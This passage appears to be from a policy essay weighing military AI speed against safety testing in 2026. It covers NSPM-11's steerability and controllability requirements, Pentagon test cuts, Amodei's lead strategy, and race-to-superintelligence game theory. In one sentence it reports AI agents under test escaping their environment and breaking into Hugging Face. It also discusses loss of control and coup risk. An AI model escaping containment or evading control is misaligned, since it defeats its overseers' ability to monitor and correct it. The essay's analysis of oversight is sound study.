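The argument for speed became a public controversy in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he also thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. At the White House on 29 September he said the race would have a winner and a loser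 and "probably" no second place, IANS reports. He signed the voluntary safety accord with AI companies the same day.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink also rejected a slowdown. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, citing Politico, reports that he thinks staying ahead in AI is probably one of the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the country must not lose this race. Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

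None of them said that safety was worthless. In a post that proposed an "AI Force", quoted by Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, Trump promised to help AI grow while "looking for BAD". Their claim is about priority, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. Armed forces that field AI sooner and improve it faster gain an advantage.
2. A rival is close enough that delay could give it the lead.
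3. A rival with the lead could do great harm, which American safety work would not prevent.
4. If a fielded system turns out to be badly aligned, its users can find and correct the fault before it does comparable harm.
5. Delaying a system for safety work therefore usually causes more harm than it prevents.

A simple calculation shows how much the case for speed depends on a close rival, a decisive lead and recoverable failures. Suppose a month of extra testing lowers the chance of a serious failure by *q* and raises the chance of losing the lead by *p*. If the failure would do harm *F* and losing the lead would do harm *L*, testing is worth the delay only when *q*·*F* is greater than *p*·*L*. Take illustrative values of 5 percentage points for *q*, 100 for *F*, 1 percentage point for *p* and 1,000 for *L*. Testing then prevents 5 units of expected harm but adds 10, so the military should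 field the system now.

Any one of three changes would reverse the decision and favour testing. If the rival is further behind and *p* is only 0.2 per cent, the harm from delay falls to 2 units. It also falls to 2 if the lead matters less and *L* is 200. If nobody can undo the failure and *F* is 1,000, testing prevents 50 units of harm, five times the harm from delay.

### How close the rival is, and what a lead is worth

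Michael put the American lead at six to twelve months and said that the latest government evaluation had found it was growing. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations the country was ahead "by a lot". These statements are in tension with the case for haste, because a month of testing is less of a threat to a larger lead.

Advocates of speed reply that the lead to measure is in deployment rather than in models. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to real operations, so a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly". Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon is slow to deploy AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that it has not moved beyond experiments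 even where AI has proven results. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the department itself concluded it was lagging behind.

The rival is therefore probably closer in deploying AI than in developing models. But much of the delay that Hegseth complains about comes from committees, contracts, hiring and offices that refuse to share data. The Pentagon could reduce all of these delays without shortening any test of a model's behaviour.

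The best evidence that a lead could be decisive comes from cyber operations. The National Security Agency has been testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model can break into highly protected foreign networks. A former senior official compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament", according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises New York Times reporting. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal, because the side with the better model can find flaws in its rival's networks before the rival knows they exist. For conventional war, advocates of speed cite operational experience. After American forces used AI in Venezuela and Iran, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Axios that such experience was one of the biggest differences between the American and Chinese militaries (*Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, 2026).

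Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, sees the same war with Iran as evidence that no one will hold a commanding lead. Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI spread so easily that they let smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest. If so, a slow military still suffers, but being first gives little lasting advantage, and Trump is wrong to describe a race without a second place. Michael's own example of distillation supports the same conclusion, because rivals who copy American models benefit from each American advance. The remedy for that is better security at the companies, and faster fielding by the Pentagon does little to prevent the copying.

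### Whether use finds faults faster than testing

The main objection to putting speed first is that a system that fails in use does not add to military strength. A commander who relies on a faulty targeting aid may be worse off than one who has none. The Nation (2026) predicts that the Pentagon's haste will almost certainly produce flawed weapons. Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation.

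Advocates answer that soldiers find faults faster than testers do. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out corrections faster than an enemy can adapt. In his speech he complained that the department never accepts failure and so never learns. An Army official told the same Senate hearing that "speed is more important than perfection", and a Navy official described an office meant to "fail fast". In a February speech reported by The Washington Times (2026), Meink argued that a weapon that works perfectly but costs too much to build in quantity is a failed programme.

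This answer is strong for software that many people use every day. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in a million prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it. On GenAI.mil, with tens of millions of prompts in six months, the mistake would occur dozens of times. Long tests also suit AI badly, because the developer may replace the model before a six-month evaluation ends. No test range fully reproduces an enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

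But people have to notice a fault before they can correct it. At Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), an event about rapid adaptation, the head of an industry consortium described a language model that a government office had installed to meet cybersecurity rules. The model stripped the attachments from emails, and the senders did not realise until he told them that none had arrived. A slightly wrong ranking of targets might be harder to notice than a missing attachment, which the recipient can easily spot.

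At the same event, Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin recalled a programme to build radar countermeasures that adapt to the enemy. The engineers worked on algorithms for about two years before realising that they first needed a way to tell when the system was losing. Rapid correction therefore depends on evaluation, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who do it. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth reduced the Pentagon's operational test office by roughly half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The January memorandum requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of how many faults users find or how long those faults take to fix.

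If the department replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, it may also learn little about the new model from months of experience with the old one, because the new one can have different faults.

The answer is weakest for systems that are rarely used in real conditions and whose mistakes cannot be reversed. A missile interceptor may face only one real attack in its lifetime, which leaves little chance to learn from small failures. An adversary who finds a flaw in such a system will hide it until a war. Some alignment failures may spread before anyone can stop them. Népszava reports that in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of models and data. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that the Pentagon was as exposed to a runaway system as any other organisation. Hegseth's memorandum nevertheless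 sets the same 30-day target for models that draft contracts and models that help to plan strikes.

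## The case that military strength and safety research support each other

Some supporters of a strong military don't accept that safety work slows it down. Some argue that armed forces have good reason to fund safety research, because unreliable weapons endanger the people who use them. Others argue that a secure lead in AI gives a country time to be careful. Politicians and executives often combine the two arguments, but either could be right without the other. An army can insist on thorough testing even when its country is behind in AI, and a lead doesn't guarantee that a country will test its weapons properly before fielding them.

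### Why armed forces might pay for safety

A commander whose drones attack the wrong vehicles may lose soldiers and will probably stop using the drones. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the current directive on autonomous weapons, therefore expects self-interest to lead the military to do much of what regulation would require. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he is not very worried about a new version of the directive because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability.

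Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego 2026). An enemy would therefore have a motive to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. Research on making AI resist manipulation would protect both civilians and American power abroad.

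The Pentagon can influence developers through its contracts. If it refuses to buy models it cannot monitor, developers have a commercial reason to make monitoring work, and their civilian customers may benefit too. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the principles of NSPM-11, President Trump's June order to the security agencies, to become contract requirements.

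### What NSPM-11 asks for

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026 to replace President Biden's 2024 memorandum. It has four "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under *adaptation*, they should fit commercial or open-source AI to their own needs, and may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* covers testing and the properties every system must have. Under *accountability*, agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are answerable for this.

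The order names four properties under assurance and defines each of them.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11, paraphrased | Closest field of research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Safety engineering |
| Robustness | It maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | Resistance to unusual or hostile inputs |
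| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Alignment |
| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and take corrective action | Control |

Armies have always wanted reliable and robust equipment. Steerability means nearly the same thing as alignment, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it in a frontier model. An agency that took the requirement literally would have to pay for alignment research or stop buying such models. Trump told the agencies to prioritise research on all four properties, but he set no minimum standard, so an official could instead decide that a model is steerable because it usually follows instructions.

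Much therefore depends on how the agencies measure these properties. Trump gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, subject to funding from Congress.

The assurance pillar also covers suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Forces need this protection because a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of an operation. But the requirement could also delay a safety measure. If a developer discovers that its model behaves dangerously, it may have to persuade the government before it can change the copies in military use. The military then has to judge the danger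 itself, even though the developer usually knows the model better.

### Two readings of the order

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations assess the memo largely favourably. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that it requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. He thinks the government has accepted that it depends on models it cannot build, and is now creating the means to check them. Horowitz, the other fellow, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, especially in the principle that human commanders remain responsible. He questions whether the administration will do what it wrote, given how it has treated other limits on its power.

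The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, read the same text as removing safeguards. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that NSPM-11 repeats the commitment to civil liberties without comparable instructions for keeping it. EPIC also criticises NSPM-11's references to the privacy of American "citizens", because constitutional protections cover many non-citizens too.

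The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen mainly asks whether the systems will work and obey their commanders, while the privacy group asks what the government may do with systems that work. A surveillance program could meet all four assurance requirements and still violate people's rights. The privacy group has the better case on safeguards against government misuse, since a ban on a specific use is easier to enforce than a general promise to follow the law. However, Trump ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, so the agencies could have restored some of the missing detail.

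### The directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also told the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sets guidelines meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

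The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, but that is a stricter rule than the text sets.

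Both parties in the Senate had reasons to want a revision. Michael was answering Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, when he told the May hearing that the directive needed updating. Ernst had asked whether the department had formally reviewed if its rules were keeping pace with the growth of DAWG, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that she was worried the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen.

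Michael cited new technology, new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. He also said that different autonomous systems carry different levels of risk. A new directive could use that distinction to speed up approval for mine-clearing robots while keeping the full review for weapons that attack people. It could also relax the review for all autonomous systems. Michael and Ernst agreed that the rules were out of date, but that alone does not show whether the Pentagon will tighten or loosen them.

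The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so any changes are not publicly known. It may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without releasing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a related case in which the military approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

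An update would also have to settle what the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under the current definition, a program can recommend hundreds of targets to an officer, who has seconds to approve each, and still not count as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, though not replaced.

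Congress may act first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would write the directive's review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require that operators be able to intervene or shut down autonomous weapons, and that the weapons have records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December.

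### What the Pentagon has done about testing

If military demand pays for safety work, the evidence should appear in the budget and staffing of weapons testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent test office, which Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own programmes. The office oversees tests under realistic combat conditions and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

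In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon does not seem to plan to rebuild it. Liang reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, the same year the department sought its huge increase for DAWG. The Senate committee's bill, meanwhile, would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

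The services' own test agencies still run most of the tests, as Hegseth's defenders can point out, but those agencies belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The Senate bill would repeat this arrangement for autonomous systems. It provides for a new robotics command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth is already preparing a similar command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its approved mission is to build cost-effective uncrewed systems rapidly and in large numbers. The near-term milestones Vincent lists concern careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander.

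The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is too small to give a rate for all the projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Still, the three officials' uncertainty matters because monitoring is half of what NSPM-11 means by controllability.

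The same audit found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on the projects had asked for more access to responsible-AI expertise. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors that it should address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

Some recent rules support the more hopeful view. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that instructions in effect since September treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons offers more mixed support. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service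 may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids wasteful duplication when approving a gun or a radar. For a system that runs on AI, however, someone has to decide whether a new version of the model is a material change, and a small update can alter a model's behaviour in ways that only another test would reveal.

Operational failures ought to increase demand for testing. In September three Democratic senators asked for investigations of two reported cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In one, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran, that hit an elementary school and killed an estimated 120 children. In the other, forces called off an operation to intercept a target after an intelligence report that may have contained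 information invented by AI. Investigators have not publicly confirmed AI's role in either case. If the account of Minab is right, the failure came from outdated data, which better alignment would not have fixed.

The Pentagon has therefore asked for safe AI more clearly than it has funded it. One reason may be that the officials who buy a system rarely suffer when it fails. Under the January strategy, they are judged on how fast they deploy AI, and a fault may not appear until they have moved to another job. Soldiers have a stronger interest in reliability, but they do not set the budget. Even a military that tested thoroughly would mostly pay for systems that work in its own operations, and would have less reason to fund research on preventing civilian misuse.

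### Amodei's case for a lead

The argument that a lead in AI allows more time for safety research does not depend on what the Pentagon buys. Its best-known advocate is Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and deny its adversaries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off joining than competing.

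That essay treats the lead mainly as a protection for democracy. Amodei connected it to safety research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped researchers would develop something like an MRI scan for AI models, which could reveal a tendency to deceive before it caused harm. If democracies had a clear lead as very powerful AI approached, they could use part of it to get the scan working. He thought a lead of one or two years might decide whether the scan was ready in time, and that well-enforced export controls could provide such a lead.

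In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of scaling quickly. But he had explained how he thought the two could fit together in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejected a halt or a large slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would continue, but he saw room for a modest slowdown. In his view, export controls would hold those countries back for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Common standards and regulation would restrain the race among the democracies' own companies.

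The positions are consistent if the slowdown uses up less than the whole lead. Michael estimates the American lead at six to twelve months, which at best reaches the bottom of the range Amodei had in mind. If the United States wanted to stay at least three months ahead, it could spend three to nine months on extra safety work, but it would have to rebuild its lead before doing so again. The slowdown might shrink the lead by less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, as Michael says they do, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

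The buffer also depends on the export controls, which the American government has not consistently defended. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and Amodei publicly attacked the decision the following month. The physicist Max Tegmark made a more basic objection to the entente strategy in 2024. He argued that developers are likely to build AI they cannot control before they learn how to control it, in which case the coalition would lose along with everyone else. To answer him, Amodei has to argue that the remaining safety problems are small enough to solve in the time a lead provides, which nobody can yet show.

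Another difficulty is that no single decision-maker controls the lead. The United States may be months ahead of China while its leading company is only weeks ahead of the next American one. A company that pauses alone for six months would lose its own position long before the national lead ran out. This explains why Amodei appealed to the whole industry and wants common rules. The government would probably have to make the decision to use the lead for a pause, but in 2026 both Trump and Hegseth argued for using it to go faster.

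### Whether any leader has spent its lead on safety

The argument holds only if whoever is ahead uses the extra time for safety work. Formal models can examine how a lead changes a competitor's incentives, but a few companies have already had to choose whether to use a lead this way.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back. Amodei later said the company wanted to do more safety testing and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic had used its lead as proponents of this argument recommend, but its restraint delayed the race by only a few months because a competitor could make the opposite choice.

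OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, when the company was clearly ahead of its competitors. It spent much of the time in between testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests, and cited the risk of a race as one reason for waiting. This is probably the clearest case of a leading developer delaying a product for safety. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT during those months, which sped up competition more than any other product.

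In April 2026 Anthropic again restricted a model that was ahead of its competitors. It delayed the general sale of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and first gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they had a head start in repairing their software.

In all three cases a company delayed a release, but none is known to have delayed training its next model. This matters for Amodei's argument because delaying a release protects the public from that model but gives interpretability researchers little extra time before more powerful systems arrive. There is even less evidence that governments use a lead to improve safety. In 2026 the Pentagon thought the American lead was growing, yet it asked Congress to cut the budget of its independent testers. The National Security Agency's tests of Mythos suggest that the lead gave the American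 government a possible weapon as well as giving defenders time to repair their software.

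## The case that arms competition undoes safety investment

If neither governments nor companies reliably use a lead over rivals to do safety work, money spent on safety may achieve little while the competition lasts. Two groups of critics reach that conclusion for different reasons. Some fear that people will lose control of very capable AI, and want far more alignment research than governments now fund. Others, including safety engineers, distrust the AI safety field. They think talk of future catastrophe has helped developers persuade armed forces to buy systems that would fail an ordinary safety review.

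### How a race could cancel the gains

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways a race could harm safety research. It would leave less time for alignment work and draw staff and money away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on research, and tempt programmers to loosen restraints. Grey and Segerie add that when one company cuts its testing, the others feel pressure to follow. The companies end up in much the same relative positions, but all invest less in safety than they would like.

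The result may also depend on the least careful competitor. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody can control. The chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent. If one developer's research cuts its own risk to zero, the overall chance falls only to about 19 per cent, unless the others adopt its methods.

### The Manhattan Trap

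In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race for superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all such work. They argue that the case for racing depends on believing both that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They defend neither belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should fear the race.

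A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in AI ability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. The new AI system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker country could still threaten to retaliate. But a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack first. It might hack or bomb data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, and hope the war stays limited.

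Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leading country to avoid that danger, and they find a problem with each:

- The rival may not understand what superintelligence would do. In that case it is not racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- The leader may hide its project. This is unlikely to work, because other countries can observe large data centres, their power use and their supply chains.
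- The rival may hold back because it expects to win. The race must then be close, so the leader has no spare months for safety work.

Dario Amodei proposes using part of a lead over China for safety work, but a lead long enough for careful work may also be long enough to alarm China. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not erase the lead by stealing the models.

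Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that a sudden leap in capability would make this more likely, since researchers would have little time to adapt their control methods, and that the consequences would be worst if the system could defeat every army. Even a controlled system would be dangerous, because the company, project leader or security agency running it would have the same military superiority over its own country. This would make a coup much easier, and the public would have little chance to prevent one if the project were fast and secret, so a race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

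Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race but are less sure that it would lead to war. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but the winner of the race also gains less.

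The argument is therefore hard to reject for anyone who believes in a decisive advantage, but it is much weaker against the milder belief that better AI makes an army stronger. The Department of War's January memorandum predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs" over the next decade, which could happen without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also expect that a treaty covering all military AI would fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart.

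Their argument thus has little bearing on the drones DAWG wants to buy, and more on the $46.0 billion the Pentagon requested for government-owned data centres. Katzke and Futerman recommend keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can check one without learning about the other. If the Pentagon used the same sites for both, an agreement would be harder to reach.

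### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead, in which each country prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only because it expects the rival to race. The table gives one country's score for each outcome. The trust dilemma scores are Katzke and Futerman's, and the 12 is illustrative.

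| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races: trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Country races: prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing in the trust dilemma is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these scores a country needs only slight confidence that its rival will hold back, so an agreement could last even if inspection were imperfect.

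With other scores, the country needs much more trust in its rival. If being the only one to hold back scores −20 instead of 0, the country needs to be 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. If winning alone scores 9 instead of 2, it needs to be 50 per cent sure. If winning alone scores 12, no amount of trust is enough, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

The trust dilemma therefore rests on the judgement that winning the race would be almost as bad as losing it. A president who thinks alignment is nearly solved and trusts the government with the power it would gain will disagree. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in alignment could make governments complacent. On this model, it could also make them more eager to race.

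Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared only about their own country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, though whether governments could verify one is a separate question.

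### Numerical limits and borrowed words

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, regard arguments about superintelligence as part of the problem. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations use speculative catastrophes and a supposed race with China to justify the military use of poorly tested systems. They compare this with how engineers treated nuclear power during an earlier arms race.

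Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, helped pioneer numerical risk analysis. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in daily life, which he put at about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year (100 per million people). His lower design target was 10⁻⁸ (0.01 per million), a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards, although Khlaaf and Myers West's quotation from Starr gives 0.1 per million. If all 340 million Americans faced these risks, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the 10⁻⁸ target three or four.

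Starr was an engineer who took the rivalry seriously and supported the atomic bombing of Japan, yet he could still say in advance how much risk was too much. His limits applied to civilian power stations, so they are not evidence that weapons programmes stayed cautious during the arms race. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now calculate the risks and also decide which ones to accept.

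Engineers also set numerical requirements for individual safeguards. In one common scheme, the highest permitted failure rate when a safeguard is needed ranges from one in ten at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest. Anthropic's nuclear filter missed 5.2 per cent of weapons queries in its test, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the filter is only one of several safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such numbers in the developers' safety frameworks they examine.

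They also complain that developers have borrowed engineering terms and changed their meaning. A *safety case* is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, where someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help decide that level of risk. Anthropic's policy calls for an "affirmative case" that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but it sets no numerical limit.

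The meaning of *red-teaming* has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model, then adjusting its safeguards. This finds faults but does not show how often a model will fail at a military task such as identifying targets. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast general tests of AI with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design and would never certify "vehicles" in general.

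These changes could ease military adoption if officials see a familiar term and assume that the work it usually describes has been done. Khlaaf and Myers West think the changes have also made safety easier to dismiss. In a 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and called instead for reliable power plants, although making power plants reliable is part of what safety engineers do.

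The evidence that the terms have changed is stronger than the evidence that the change influenced the Pentagon. The best example offered is Task Force Lima, which was meant to create a framework for evaluating generative AI in defence. It tested general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and its work ended with a new unit for rapid experiments. This shows that the Pentagon used looser methods, but not that safety researchers caused it to do so. By January 2026 Hegseth was openly listing testing among possible "blockers", so he did not need borrowed terms to justify weaker checks.

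### Who checks the suppliers

*The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), finds that the Pentagon often relies on companies to check their own systems. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, gave suppliers worksheets for recording how they met the department's responsible-AI principles. A review the next year found that suppliers tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website. The Pentagon has also relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing such models.

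Toh and Ayoub found a change in the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons that fits Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about missing numbers. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required tests to "ensure" that a system was robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks. The 2023 version requires tests to "provide sufficient confidence" but does not define "sufficient". In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had yet required the directive's senior review. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

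Outsiders can check very little of this. The military keeps operations secret, companies protect their software as a trade secret, and even developers can struggle to explain a model's output. Toh and Ayoub call this combination a "triple black box". The Pentagon's spending on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules on pricing and competition, also rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half of these agreements go to groups of companies, and the public records do not always name every member. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that it used for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

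The few published results show why independent checks matter. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers were right 84 per cent of the time. Newer versions may do much better, but outsiders cannot tell.

Competition with China is only part of the explanation. Toh and Ayoub link the recent changes to fear of falling behind, and the Pentagon's November 2025 plan for buying weapons tells officials to "accept more risk". But Congress began relaxing the rules on contractors' prices long before the current AI boom. In the 1990s, for example, it widened an exemption for "commercial" products, and the Pentagon has since applied that exemption to Maven licences. Part of Toh and Ayoub's report is out of date, because NSPM-11 has replaced the Biden memorandum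 whose waivers they criticise.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

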